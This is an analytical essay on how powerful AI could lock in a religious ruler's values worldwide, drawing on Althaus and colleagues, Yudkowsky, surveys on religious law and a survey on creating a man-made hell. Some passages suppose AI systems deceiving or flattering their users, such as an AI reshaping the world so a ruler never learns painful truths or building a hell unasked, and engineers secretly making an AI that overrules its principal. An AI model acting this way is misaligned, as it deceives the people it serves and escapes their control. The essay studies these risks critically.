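To follow the ruler's idealised wishes, the AI has to work out what he wants most deeply. Althaus and colleagues think his life suggests that he values enforcing his religion above everything and cares little about truth. Learning the truth would also be agonising, because he would discover that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities and that his enemies had been largely right. An AI that cared about him might therefore spare him this and reshape the world to fit his beliefs.

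The leader's record is weaker evidence than Althaus and colleagues suggest, because a man who wants to obey God and believes that God demands torture will behave just like a man who only wants to be vindicated. The two would act differently if they learned that God had made no such demand, but the leader has never had to face that discovery. If he sincerely wants to obey God, he might prefer a painful truth to a comfortable mistake. Althaus and colleagues concede in a note that most people's idealised preferences may well favour the truth, depending on how the AI idealises them.

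The result could depend on the order of the steps. Suppose the AI first models what the leader would think if he knew more. The modelled leader might learn that his school had misread its text, and then stop wanting to be more devout in the way that school requires. But if the AI first models him as more like the man he wishes to be, the modelled leader becomes more zealous and rejects whatever he is told next.

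Yudkowsky seems to prefer starting with knowledge. He says the AI can ask how a person would define wisdom if he knew more and thought faster, and then ask again from that improved position. But he also wants the AI to count only the parts of a person's mind that the person would want counted. The leader could use that rule to exclude his doubts.

Yudkowsky discusses a version of the example in which Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, yet would be indignant to find box A empty. He calls this Fred's volition "muddled" and would give it less weight when balancing it against other people's wishes. If the AI idealises only the leader, there are no other wishes to weigh against his.

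The leader must also agree to let the AI overrule his orders in the name of a wiser version of himself, when he could ask for one that obeys. His engineers might secretly build an AI that overrules him, but Yudkowsky gives a reason to distrust people who do this. Nobody should believe a politician who claims to be carrying out someone's true wishes while that person protests.

### Surveys on religion and science

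To show how common the attitude they describe is, Althaus and colleagues cite the World Values Survey, which asks people whether they agree that "whenever science and religion conflict, religion is always right". Answers vary widely between countries. CEDMO's *Science vs. religion* (2024) gives the figures for the Czech Republic and Slovakia.

| Country | Survey | Share who side with religion |
|---|---|---|
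| Pakistan | 2017–22 wave | Over 90%, according to Althaus and colleagues |
| Pakistan | 2012 | At least 96%, calculated below |
| Iran | 2020 | Over 50%, according to Althaus and colleagues |
| Slovakia | 2022 | 31.2% |
| United States | Not stated | 30%, according to Althaus and colleagues |
| Czech Republic | 2022 | 17.8% |

The 2012 figure for Pakistan follows from summary statistics. In the World Values Survey (2021) data file, 1,190 people answered on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree). Their average was 1.340 and the standard deviation was 0.556. If *a* is the share who answered 3 and *b* the share who answered 4, these two numbers imply:

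*a* + 3*b* ≈ 0.042

So at most 4.2 percent can have disagreed. That supports the figure of over 90 percent for the later survey.

But someone who believes that science and religion never really conflict can agree with the statement without rejecting any scientific evidence. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Public Face of Science Across the World* reports a Pew finding that most people in Muslim-majority countries see no such conflict, so this may be common. The Iranian figure, from the World Values Survey (2023) file, also has the usual weakness of face-to-face surveys in Iran.

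These surveys also provide no evidence about rulers, who may be more devout or more cynical than the public. They are more relevant to proposals that would let everyone help decide the future.

### If goodness depends on God's command

Suppose an AI showed the Taliban that educating girls lengthens lives and makes families richer. A minister who judged rules by their effects on people would have to reconsider the ban on girls' education, but one who thought an act was right simply because God commanded it could accept all the evidence and still support the ban. The second view is called divine command ethics, and it could block much of what Shulman hopes for.

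The classic objection comes from Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or it is pious because they love it. Monotheists face the same question about God's commands. If an act is good only because God commands it, then cruelty would be good if he commanded it. If he commands it because it is already good, its goodness does not come from his command, and people or AIs could study goodness directly.

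Robert Adams, an American philosopher, developed the best-known modern defence of divine command theory from the 1970s onwards. He held that an act is wrong if it goes against the commands of a loving God. In his later work he added that things are good to the extent that they resemble God, so goodness does not depend on commands. On his view, a command to be cruel for its own sake could not come from a loving God and would create no duty.

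Adams's version avoids making cruelty good, but it also makes human welfare relevant again. If an AI showed that a rule caused great misery and did no good, believers who accept this version would have a reason to doubt that a loving God gave that rule.

Muslim theologians have argued for more than a thousand years about how far morality depends on revelation. The Ash'ari school, which has been very influential among Sunnis, held that acts are right or wrong because of what God commands. The rival Mu'tazili school held that people can recognise some right and wrong by reason alone, and most Twelver Shia theologians agree. Iran's ruling clerics are Twelvers, so their tradition allows moral arguments from outside scripture, at least in principle.

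A believer can also defend deferring to revelation without holding that God's commands are what make things good. Patients follow a good doctor's advice even when they don't understand it, because the doctor knows more. If God knows everything, a person whose reasoning conflicts with God's word should assume that he has missed something.

This is reasonable if the text really comes from God and he has understood it. But both are factual questions that an AI could investigate. Even the strictest believer in divine commands has to care about history, because a command that God never gave does not bind anyone. The Saudi crown prince's theory, for example, depends on how many people passed on each report about the Prophet. If an AI showed that someone had invented a report generations later, that finding might do more to change a ruling than any study of the harm the ruling caused.

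### Whether locking in a true doctrine would be bad

If a doctrine were true in every detail, future generations would gain nothing by revising it. A believer can say without contradicting himself that lock-in would protect them from error, and the argument is stronger if he thinks people who lose their faith will suffer forever.

But even if his scripture is true, his school must also have interpreted it correctly on every point that the AI enforces. Suppose he has no doubts about the text and is 95 percent sure of each of twenty independent rulings. The chance that all twenty are correct is 0.95²⁰, about 36 percent, so he would probably be making at least one mistake permanent. If an eternal afterlife is at stake, that mistake could also be extremely serious.

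Some doctrines also value free belief, such as the Second Vatican Council's teaching on religious liberty. According to Quran 2:256, there is no compulsion in religion, though jurists disagree about how broadly the verse applies. If God wants people to choose their faith, a state that designed its citizens' beliefs would go against God's will even if those beliefs were true.

The believer should also consider that another religion might lock in its values first. A devout Sunni would presumably be appalled if Iran made Twelver law permanent worldwide, however sincere its clerics were. But if certainty justifies lock-in, the clerics' certainty justifies it as much as his does. The first group to build a powerful enough AI would decide which religion is locked in, and there is no reason to expect that group to follow the true one.

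No religion has a majority of the world's people. Christians make up about 30 percent and Muslims about 23 percent, and both are divided into many churches and schools. A believer who did not know who would control the AI would therefore be safer if nobody could lock in a religion. Yudkowsky's hypothetical al-Qaeda programmers reason in much the same way. The argument is weaker for a ruler who already knows he will be first, so religious governments would probably agree more easily on a rule against lock-in before any of them had a clear lead.

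### Aligning AI with a mostly religious world

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who is an atheist, thinks AI researchers have largely ignored religion. More than 80 percent of people are religious, and about 73 percent belong to the four largest faiths. He argues that if AI is to be aligned with the values people actually have, much of the work must concern religious values. He does not expect religion to fade before advanced AI arrives, because religious countries tend to have higher birth rates.

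Miller also thinks religious values may be unusually hard for an AI to learn. Engineers can correct an AI that delivers the wrong pizza, but if a devout Christian or Muslim mainly wants to reach heaven, nobody can report back on whether the AI's advice worked. A devout Buddhist might ask for help escaping desire, though the AI's designers had expected users to list their desires.

Wei Dai doubted that anyone could safely ban AIs from doing philosophy, but he also fears that engineers will succeed, and that AIs will keep people in their current religions because those people say they value faith. He reports that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, doubted that many people would want this from their AI.

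An AI can serve religious people without supporting theocracy. Most Iranians in GAMAAN's survey believed in God but wanted religious rules kept out of legislation. An AI that respected both views would help people pray but would not help the state force them to. It might act differently in countries where more believers want religious law.

Dai would like AIs to encourage good reasoning, which he expects would lead people to give up false religious beliefs. Miller objects that this could amount to indoctrination. Dai replies that teaching people how to reason is different from telling them what to conclude, though he admits that nobody yet understands good reasoning well enough to teach it this way. Miller thinks the problem would remain even if someone did, because many believers would say that good reasoning puts revelation above observation, and an AI that taught them otherwise would be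 taking a side.

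## What a dominant theocracy would forbid and enforce worldwide

If reflection did not soften a religious ruler's aims, a regime that dominated the world could force those aims on billions of people who do not share its faith. Whether it would want to do so depends partly on who it thinks must obey its law. Religious regimes have differed widely on this, and a weak regime may claim authority over fewer people than it would if it were strong.

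### Claims beyond the border

The Islamic State, an armed group that seized much of Iraq and Syria, made the broadest claim to authority of recent times. In June 2014 it declared its leader caliph, told all Muslims they owed him allegiance, and said that other Muslim governments lost their legitimacy wherever his authority reached. It ordered the Christians of Mosul to convert, pay a special tax, leave or die. It considered the Yazidis, another religious minority, pagans with no right to keep their religion, and its fighters killed or enslaved thousands of them.

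The group's magazine defended this slavery with old rules about captives taken in war. Faisal had argued for abolition on the grounds that slavery no longer met Islam's conditions, but that did not answer a group that claimed to be meeting them. In an open letter of September 2014, more than 120 Muslim scholars replied to the group that Muslims had abolished slavery by universal consensus and that nobody could bring it back.

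Iran's claim is more ambiguous. Article 154 of its constitution promises not to interfere in other nations' internal affairs, but also to support the struggles of the oppressed everywhere. In February 1989 Khomeini went further and issued a fatwa calling on Muslims to kill Salman Rushdie, a British novelist, over his book *The Satanic Verses*. Rushdie had never been subject to Iranian law. The book's Japanese translator was stabbed to death in 1991, and in 2022 an attacker in New York State blinded Rushdie in one eye. Iran's government said in 1998 that it would not carry out the fatwa, but its clerics never withdrew it.

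Saudi Arabia spread its doctrine mostly with money. By its own count in the early 2000s, it had helped pay for about 1,500 mosques and 210 Islamic centres in countries without Muslim majorities. Mohammed bin Salman told The Washington Post in 2018 that Western allies had encouraged this spending during the Cold War to resist Soviet influence. The mosques taught people abroad what the kingdom's scholars thought God required, but Saudi judges did not claim authority over those people.

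The Taliban have made the narrowest claim. They say they have no ambitions outside Afghanistan, and their 2024 morality law covers only people living there. But Hibatullah's title, Commander of the Faithful, has no territorial limit, and al-Qaeda's leader pledged allegiance to him in 2016. The Taliban's restraint may also reflect how little they could do abroad, so it is weak evidence of what they would do with much greater power.

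Secular states also differ from theocratic movements in ambition. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus and colleagues) contrasts the global caliphate that Osama bin Laden wanted with the aims of today's China and Russia, which focus on territory they claim on historical grounds. The paper adds that nobody can be sure either country would stop there.

No large Christian state now claims authority over the world. The Catholic Church believes it has a mission to everyone, but has officially rejected religious coercion since 1965. In a 2023 survey that Althaus and colleagues cite, about 20 percent of American adults, or roughly 50 million people, agreed that God has called Christians to exercise dominion over all areas of American society. The statement concerns only the United States.

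### What believers want for other people

Many Muslims who want sharia as their country's law do not want it to bind non-Muslims. For *The World’s Muslims* (2013), Pew Research Center asked supporters of sharia whether it should apply to all citizens. At least half said yes in only five of 21 countries: Egypt, Kyrgyzstan, Afghanistan, Jordan and Indonesia.

| Country | Muslims who want sharia as the law of the land | Supporters who would apply it to non-Muslims | Supporters who would execute people who leave Islam |
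|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 99% | 61% | 79% |
| Pakistan | 84% | 34% | 76% |
| Indonesia | 72% | 50% | 18% |
| Kazakhstan | 10% | 19% | 4% |

Pew did not ask opponents of sharia the later questions, so multiplying the columns gives a rough minimum for all Muslims in each country. At least 60 percent of Afghan Muslims wanted sharia for everyone, compared with 29 percent in Pakistan and 2 percent in Kazakhstan. At least 78 percent in Afghanistan and 64 percent in Pakistan favoured executing people who leave Islam, while the minimum was 13 percent in Indonesia and below 1 percent in Kazakhstan.

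Pakistan's seemingly inconsistent answers fit an old view that religious law governs the religious community. On that view, a Christian may live by Christian rules, but a Muslim who stops believing remains subject to Islamic law and can be punished for leaving. A regime could therefore truthfully say that it imposed its law only on Muslims while imposing it on many people who had lost their faith.

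In the same survey, more than four fifths of the Muslims interviewed said that non-Muslims in their country could practise their faith freely and that this was a good thing, according to The Irish Times' *Most Muslims want sharia law to hold sway in their countries*.

In newer surveys, Pew Research Center has asked only about religious law for members of the religion. Its *Comparing Levels of Religious Nationalism Around the World* (January 2025) reports that about nine in ten Muslims in Bangladesh, Indonesia and Malaysia want sharia to be the official law for Muslims, compared with 32 percent in Turkey. About a third of Israeli Jews want Jewish law to be the state's law for Jews, but the share is about nine in ten among the most observant groups and 4 percent among secular Jews.

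Most of these people probably do not want clerics to rule. In Bangladesh, 86 percent of adults thought their country could be both a Muslim state and a democracy, as did 80 percent in Malaysia. Support for religious law is much more common than support for theocracy.

### Protected but unequal

Muslim rulers traditionally gave some non-Muslims a protected status called *dhimma*. Jews and Christians could keep their religion, property and family law if they paid a special tax, the *jizya*, and accepted a lower legal standing. They usually could not hold authority over Muslims, and a Muslim woman could not marry a non-Muslim man. The Ottoman Empire formally abolished the tax in the 1850s.

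Iran's constitution recognises Jews, Christians and Zoroastrians, who have their own seats in parliament and may follow their own rules on marriage and inheritance. But they can't become president, and the constitution gives Baha'is no protection.

In a worldwide Islamic state, legal protection for non-Muslims would depend heavily on which school of law the rulers followed. The Shafi'i and Hanbali schools mostly limited protection to Jews, Christians and Zoroastrians. Hanafi jurists extended it to nearly all non-Arab polytheists, which helped Muslim dynasties in India justify ruling Hindus without trying to convert them all. About four in ten people worldwide are Hindu, Buddhist or have no religion, so the narrower rule would leave billions without a recognised right to their way of life.

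Earlier Muslim empires also had practical reasons for tolerance. They had too few officials to closely supervise their large non-Muslim populations, so they left communities to run their own affairs. AI could make close supervision possible with few officials, so a regime that tolerated other religions only for convenience would lose that reason.

### What three regimes forbid now

These regimes' current laws are the best available guide to what they would enforce elsewhere. The table covers Iran, Afghanistan and Saudi Arabia. "Death possible" means that a judge may impose a death sentence, not that courts regularly do.

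| | Iran | Afghanistan | Saudi Arabia | Shared or local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving Islam | Death possible, though the penal code does not name the crime | Death possible for men under Hanafi law | Death possible, without a statute | Shared |
| Blasphemy | Death for insulting the Prophet | Death possible under Hanafi law | Death possible, without a statute | Shared |
| Other worship | Christians, Jews and Zoroastrians may worship; Baha'is have no legal protection | A few Sikhs and Hindus may worship; leaving the Hanafi school brings two years in prison | No churches or temples; officials usually tolerate private worship | All restrict it, with different exceptions |
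| Sex and marriage | Sex outside marriage and gay sex are crimes, sometimes capital; men may have four wives | As in Iran | As in Iran | Shared |
| Women's schooling and work | Women attend university; a husband can object to some jobs | No school after sixth grade; most government and aid jobs closed to women | Women attend university and do most jobs | Afghan |
| Women's dress | Women must cover their hair, but enforcement varies | Women must cover body and face | Women must dress modestly, but need not cover their hair | Details local |
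| Images and music | Censors control films and concerts; women may not sing solo to men | Bans on pictures of living things and on music | Cinemas and concerts are legal | Mostly Afghan |
| Interest | Banks pay "profit" under Islamic contracts | The central bank wants all banks to use Islamic contracts | Banks charge interest | Shared in doctrine, not in practice |

Courts use the harshest penalties unevenly. Iran hanged two men for blasphemy in May 2023, but its last known execution for apostasy (leaving Islam) was in 1990. In 2015 a Saudi court sentenced the poet Ashraf Fayadh to death for apostasy, but judges later changed the sentence to eight years in prison and 800 lashes. A digest of reports on religious freedom (Buckingham, 2025) lists an Afghan law that prohibits conversion from Islam.

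The rules shared by Iran, Saudi Arabia and Taliban-ruled Afghanistan mostly come from old Islamic jurisprudence (fiqh) on which the major legal schools largely agreed. Local rules, such as Hibatullah's ban on schooling for older girls, depend more on particular rulers. A dominant regime like Saudi Arabia's would therefore probably leave girls' schools, cinemas and banks open, while one like the Taliban's would probably close or restrict them. Both would probably punish people who openly rejected Islam.

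A blasphemy law would affect more people than an apostasy law, because it can also be used against people who never belonged to the religion. Pakistan sentenced Asia Bibi, a Christian farm worker, to death for blasphemy in 2010, and its supreme court acquitted her eight years later. Under a strict enough law, a Christian might risk prosecution for saying publicly that Muhammad was not a prophet.

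Even the shared rules could change. The Quran prescribes punishment in the afterlife for abandoning Islam but no earthly penalty, so jurists rely on hadith for the death sentence. Mahmud Shaltut, who led al-Azhar from 1958 to 1963, thought that hadith passed on by single narrators could not justify such a penalty. Mohammed bin Salman's theory of hadith supports the same view, although he has not applied it to apostasy. Other Muslims, including Ashrof (2025) in *Why Muslim Nations Must Abandon Apostasy Laws?*, want apostasy laws repealed.

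### How many countries have such laws

Blasphemy laws are common, and most countries that have them are not theocracies. USCIRF (2023), a US government commission on religious freedom, found that 95 countries criminalize insulting or offending religious feelings, figures or symbols. They include 16 in Europe and 13 in the Americas, according to Baptist Standard's *Commission identifies 95 countries with blasphemy laws*.

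Other organisations count somewhat fewer countries with blasphemy laws. Humanists International, a federation of non-religious groups, counted 89 in 2024. Of these, seven allowed the death penalty, 63 allowed prison and 19 had fines or other lesser penalties. *Preface to the 2025 edition* of its annual report (Ardiente, 2025) did not give a newer figure. Humanists UK's *Most people worldwide live under blasphemy laws* counts 91 countries and says 57 percent of the world's population lives under such laws. Pew Research Center's *Four-in-ten countries and territories worldwide had blasphemy laws in 2019* found them in 79 of 198 countries and territories.

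Laws against leaving a religion are much rarer. Pew Research Center counted 22 countries with them in 2019, including 13 in the Middle East and North Africa and none in Europe or the Americas. Most of the world's roughly fifty Muslim-majority countries therefore have no such law. The National Secular Society's *Death sentence for apostasy in nearly a dozen countries, report says* (2021) gives a lower total of 17. It also reports that in at least 11 countries, all with Muslim majorities, a person could in effect face death for declaring atheism or changing religion.

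The totals differ partly because judges in some countries punish these acts without a written law. USCIRF's *Legislation Factsheet* (2018) listed Saudi Arabia, and Afghanistan under the republic, as having no penalty for blasphemy in written law, but the commission later named Saudi Arabia as one of five countries that could execute people for blasphemy. Counts of executions would also miss killings outside the courts. *Killing in the Name of God*, a report on the 12 states where offences against religion can carry the death penalty, also examines such killings when the state takes part or is complicit.

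The trend in blasphemy laws is mixed. Humanists International says ten countries repealed theirs during roughly a decade of campaigning. But Denmark, which had abolished its law in 2017, made it a crime in 2023 to treat holy books improperly in public.

### Altered bodies and artificial minds

Current laws contain little about technologies that do not exist yet. Religious authorities have ruled on some existing ways of altering the body, and they disagree sharply.

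Khomeini permitted sex-change surgery in the 1980s, and Iran helps some patients pay for it. The Vatican said in 2024 that such operations, as a rule, risk threatening the dignity a person has had from conception. Ali Khamenei allowed couples to use donated eggs and sperm under certain conditions, although most Sunni authorities forbid this. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, which advises Muslim states, banned human cloning in 1997. Jurists who oppose altering healthy bodies often cite Quran 4:119, in which Satan vows to make people change God's creation, but they generally allow doctors to repair injuries.

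A dominant Iran might permit some bodily alterations that a dominant Catholic or Saudi authority would forbid. Genetic enhancement and radical life extension would need new rulings, and existing rulings are too inconsistent to predict what those would be.

Religious authorities have said less about whether a machine could have a mind. In *Antiqua et Nova*, a January 2025 note, the Vatican called AI a product of human intelligence rather than a form of it, and warned against treating it as a substitute for God. Hibatullah's government might start instead from a well-known hadith, which says that on the day of judgment God will order the makers of images to bring their creations to life, and that they will fail. Jurists who forbid pictures of living things rely on hadiths like this one.

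These two starting points could lead to opposite policies, though this is speculation. The Taliban might ban artificial people as a worse offence than pictures. A government that saw AI only as a product might build as many artificial minds as it liked and ignore any sign that they could suffer. Althaus and colleagues worry that fanatical regimes could profit from digital minds in ways that cause extreme suffering. A secular government that denied machine consciousness could do the same.

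A regime might also do harm by preventing good things. Althaus and colleagues call fanatics' preferences "fussy", meaning that most possible worlds would violate at least one of their rules. Respect for human rights is easier to satisfy, because it mainly requires people not to kill, torture or oppress each other and is compatible with many ways of life. A regime with a long list of religious rules would allow far fewer. It might prevent people from creating huge numbers of happy digital beings, and nobody would be left to object.

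Many non-religious people would also dislike a future filled with blissful digital beings, so this risk is not purely religious. But a secular electorate could change its mind after meeting a few of them. A regime that punished people for arguing that digital beings should exist would be less likely to find out whether it was wrong.

### A survey about creating hell

The most disturbing possibility is that a regime would use AI to punish people forever. Many religious people believe that God made a hell, and Althaus and colleagues wanted to know how many people would want humans to make one.

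The survey covered 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the analysis used the answers of 1,084. The analysis excluded people who failed attention checks, did not report answering with complete honesty, or gave an implausible age. Respondents also said what share of humanity deserves an extremely happy life and what share deserves unbearable pain forever, and the analysis excluded anyone whose two answers added up to more than 110 percent.

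Respondents rated three statements on a seven-point scale. To count as "consistent and concerning" on a statement, a person had to do all of the following:

1. Agree with the statement, by choosing 5 or higher.
2. Choose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer extreme, unbearable pain.
3. Say that at least 1 percent of all people deserve unbearable pain forever. That would be about 80 million people today.

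| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| If hell did not exist, people should create it to punish all evil people forever | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

More than half of the respondents analysed thought that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever, and a quarter put the share at 7 percent or more.

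The pattern does not follow religion closely. China, where most respondents were atheist or agnostic, is in the higher group, and mostly Muslim Pakistan is in the lower one. People who wanted to create hell tended to score higher on a measure of sadism (a correlation of 0.25) and on items about fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37). One of those items was the claim that some texts, people or traditions are always correct and should never be doubted. The correlations are modest, and many people who agreed with that claim did not want to create hell.

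### How far to trust the survey

Questions about creating a hell are abstract, and people paid to fill in surveys often rush. Althaus and colleagues suggest that some respondents may have read the question as a chance to condemn evil people. Others may have been defending hell as a deterrent.

Pakistan shows how much the result depends on cross-checking. Only 13 percent of its sample passed the tests for inclusion. Of those, 51 percent agreed that people should create hell, but only 25 percent also chose "Forever", and 10.5 percent met all three conditions. This inconsistency suggests that many of those who passed were still answering carelessly. Althaus and colleagues call this their least reliable sample, so Pakistan's place in the lower group may mean little.

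The comparison between countries is also weaker because one company, Prolific, recruited the American and British samples, while another, Positly, recruited the other four. The companies' users can differ a great deal even within one country. Among Americans, 39 percent of those from Prolific were atheist or agnostic, compared with about 14 percent of a group from Positly. Professionals translated the questions, but the meaning of some may still have changed. The gap between Britain and China could therefore reflect who answered as well as what the two publics believe.

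When Althaus and colleagues kept only the 748 most careful respondents, support fell somewhat but the pattern was similar. The survey is decent evidence that a minority in each sample expressed these views consistently, but it doesn't reliably show how large that minority is in any country, and it provides no evidence about rulers.

It is also unclear whether people who gave these answers would act on them. Althaus and colleagues reply that powerful AI could narrow the gap between answering and acting, since a ruler might only have to tell the AI what he wanted. They compare this with aerial bombing, which lets people kill thousands they could never have killed by hand.

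### Why religious doctrine does not ask for a man-made hell

Althaus and colleagues know of no serious theologian who has proposed using technology to build a hell. In both Christianity and Islam, final judgment belongs to God, so most believers would regard the idea as blasphemy.

In several hadith, the Prophet Muhammad forbids people to punish with fire, because that punishment belongs to God. Muslim critics cited this rule in 2015, after the Islamic State burned a captured Jordanian pilot alive and released a film of it. People who reject one cruel punishment may still support others. Al-Azhar's Ahmed al-Tayeb condemned the burning but said that the killers deserved death, crucifixion or the loss of their limbs.

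The same scriptures contain material a fanatic could use. Verse 4:56 of the Quran says that God will replace the burnt skin of unbelievers so that they keep feeling the punishment. Thomas Aquinas wrote that the saved will see the suffering of the damned and rejoice in it. Two hadith in a collection that Sunnis revere say that 100 or even 1,000 people are bound for hell for every one bound for paradise.

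Many believers read such passages differently or give more weight to mercy. Some Christians hold that God will eventually save everyone, or that the damned will cease to exist instead of suffering forever. Sufism, a mystical tradition within Islam, also stresses God's mercy. In Hinduism and Buddhism, the nearest equivalent of hell is temporary.

Althaus and colleagues describe a few ways someone might still create a hell. A fanatic might try to make scripture come true, as the Islamic State did when it wasted resources on holding Dabiq, a Syrian town of little military value that a prophecy names as the site of a final battle. A flattering AI might build the afterlife its user expected without being asked. Or a ruler who enjoyed cruelty might look for a religious excuse. All three are speculative, and no existing religious state has a law or policy that leads directly to any of them.

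The desire for such punishment does not require religion either. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* with a fantasy of torturing Hitler, though he says he would never want to act on it. Political prisons in officially atheist states have often been crueller than deterrence or interrogation required.

Althaus and colleagues want any agreement on governing the world after AGI to ban the deliberate infliction of extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being. Believers who think that only God may inflict the punishments of hell could accept this without giving up any doctrine, but governments that flog people or cut off hands would find it harder to agree to.

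### Religious law as a limit on rulers

At least in theory, a ruler subject to God's law has less freedom than one who makes the law himself. The legal scholar Noah Feldman argues in *The Fall and Rise of the Islamic State* (2008) that this restraint once worked in practice. Roughly, he says that rulers needed scholars, who controlled the interpretation of sharia, to declare their government lawful, and the scholars could refuse. In the nineteenth century the Ottoman state wrote much of the law into codes. Courts could then apply the codes without the scholars, and no parliament or independent judiciary became strong enough to replace the scholars as a check on the ruler. Feldman thinks many Muslims who call for sharia today are asking for a government that obeys the law.

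His argument has some historical support. In 1876 the Ottoman Empire's chief jurist issued a fatwa authorising the removal of Sultan Abdülaziz. But ministers and soldiers had already planned the coup, so the fatwa may have been more a justification for the sultan's removal than its cause.

Traditional law also limits what officials can punish. The Quran requires four witnesses to prove adultery and orders eighty lashes for an accuser who cannot produce them. It also tells believers not to spy on one another, and the Taliban's limits on their own morality inspectors follow the same principle. These rules make some harsh penalties hard to apply without a confession.

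If judges accepted recordings from AI surveillance in place of witnesses, a penalty that courts had rarely been able to impose could become routine. Jurists might refuse because the old rules required eyewitnesses, but a ruler might ignore their refusal.

In all three current regimes, the ruler outranks or appoints the scholars, so the restraint Feldman describes is weak. A dominant regime modeled on any of them would keep the penalties of religious law without the independent jurists who once limited its use. Independent scholars abroad can still object, but a world government could silence them.

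Religious law also imposes duties on the rich. Muslims above a minimum level of wealth owe *zakat*, usually 2.5 percent a year of their savings and certain other assets. The money must go to purposes named in the Quran, such as helping the poor, relieving debtors and freeing slaves. A theocracy that enforced this duty honestly might leave fewer people destitute than a dictatorship that recognised no obligation to the poor. But jurists have traditionally reserved most zakat for Muslims, so a worldwide regime would have to decide whether poor people of other religions could receive it.

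### The death toll of secular regimes

Secular ideologies caused most of the worst mass killings of the past two centuries. Althaus and colleagues list 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people and together killed 266 million. The ten worst account for 181 million of those deaths. They judge that fanatical ideology was a major cause of eight of those ten, including the atrocities of Hitler, Stalin and Mao.

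The clearest religious case among the ten is the Taiping Rebellion, which killed more than 20 million people in nineteenth-century China. Its leader claimed to be a messiah, and his followers fought a holy war to rid the world of demons. About half the deaths probably came from direct violence and the rest from famine and disease.

Althaus and colleagues also sorted the deaths by type of regime and by motive, using only episodes that killed more than 500,000 people.

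| Category | Deaths | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Totalitarian regimes | 153 million | 60% |
| Authoritarian regimes | 76 million | 30% |
| Democracies | Not stated | Under 3% |
| Fanatical actors under any regime | 174 million | 69% |
| Non-fanatical actors under any regime | 40 million | 16% |

The categories overlap, since 138 million of the deaths caused by fanatical actors occurred under totalitarian regimes. Althaus and colleagues are not historians and call many of their classifications uncertain. Where the records allow, they count only intentional killings, so they leave out about 30 million deaths in Mao's Great Leap Forward and 25 to 30 million in famines under British rule in India. Including the Chinese famine would make the record of secular ideology even worse.

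These figures do not show that theocracy is safer. The starting date of 1800 excludes Europe's wars of religion and most of the Atlantic and Arab slave trades, each of which killed more than 15 million people. Theocracies have also governed few people since then, and none has had an army or economy like that of Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union. A fair comparison would adjust each kind of regime's death toll for the power it had, which Althaus and colleagues do not do.

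Death tolls also leave out much of the harm. North Korea has caused a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades, far fewer than Stalin did, but it controls nearly every part of its people's lives. The Taliban's ban on girls' education affects millions of people, though it kills few directly.

### Theocracy compared with secular dictatorship

How a secular dictator compares with a theocrat depends on the dictator's aims. One who believes he is leading history towards its goal resembles a religious fanatic, but another may want only wealth and power. In an online discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a co-author argues that such "pure conquerors" would be less dangerous in the long run. They would have no reason to make anyone suffer forever, and they would be more willing to bargain and to reconsider their aims.

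That seems right about motives, but a conqueror could still do enormous harm through indifference. Leopold II of Belgium ran the Congo for profit, and his rule is one of the two atrocities in the top ten that Althaus and colleagues attribute mainly to something other than fanaticism. A theocrat has at least published some of the rules he claims to obey, so his subjects can appeal to them, while the subjects of a ruler with no principles have nothing to appeal to.

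A secular ideologue may be worse than either, because he can treat whole classes or races as obstacles and has no tradition that protects some of them. Under Nazi doctrine, Jews had no equivalent of *dhimma* and could not escape by converting. Revolutionary movements also tend to widen their definition of the enemy when members compete to prove their loyalty, as in the French Terror and Mao's Cultural Revolution. Religious movements can do this too. The Islamic State killed other Muslims for lacking piety, although its critics could cite established schools of law to condemn the killings.

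Two features make theocracy more worrying as a permanent government. It may treat leaving the ruling religion as a crime even when the person poses no political threat, whereas a dictator who only wants power can ignore private unbelief. Some of its supporters also expect a reward after death, which makes them harder to deter. During its war with Iraq in the 1980s, Iran sent boys to clear the way for attacks, and recruiters promised them paradise. Belief in an afterlife strengthens this danger but is not its only source, since communist and nationalist movements have also found volunteers willing to die.

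Belief in an afterlife can also restrain a ruler. A theocrat who applied Mohammed bin Salman's rule about leaving some sins to God could tolerate much that he thought sinful. A secular revolutionary who expects no final judgment may feel that justice has to happen now, though no survey has tested whether this makes such people more punitive.

The kind of theocracy would probably matter more than the choice between theocracy and secular dictatorship. A worldwide theocracy that let people leave the faith, protected Hindus and atheists, and answered to independent jurists might be less oppressive than many secular dictatorships of the last century. One that combined Hibatullah's personal authority with the Islamic State's claim to rule everyone would be among the worst governments in history, and its subjects would have nowhere to flee.
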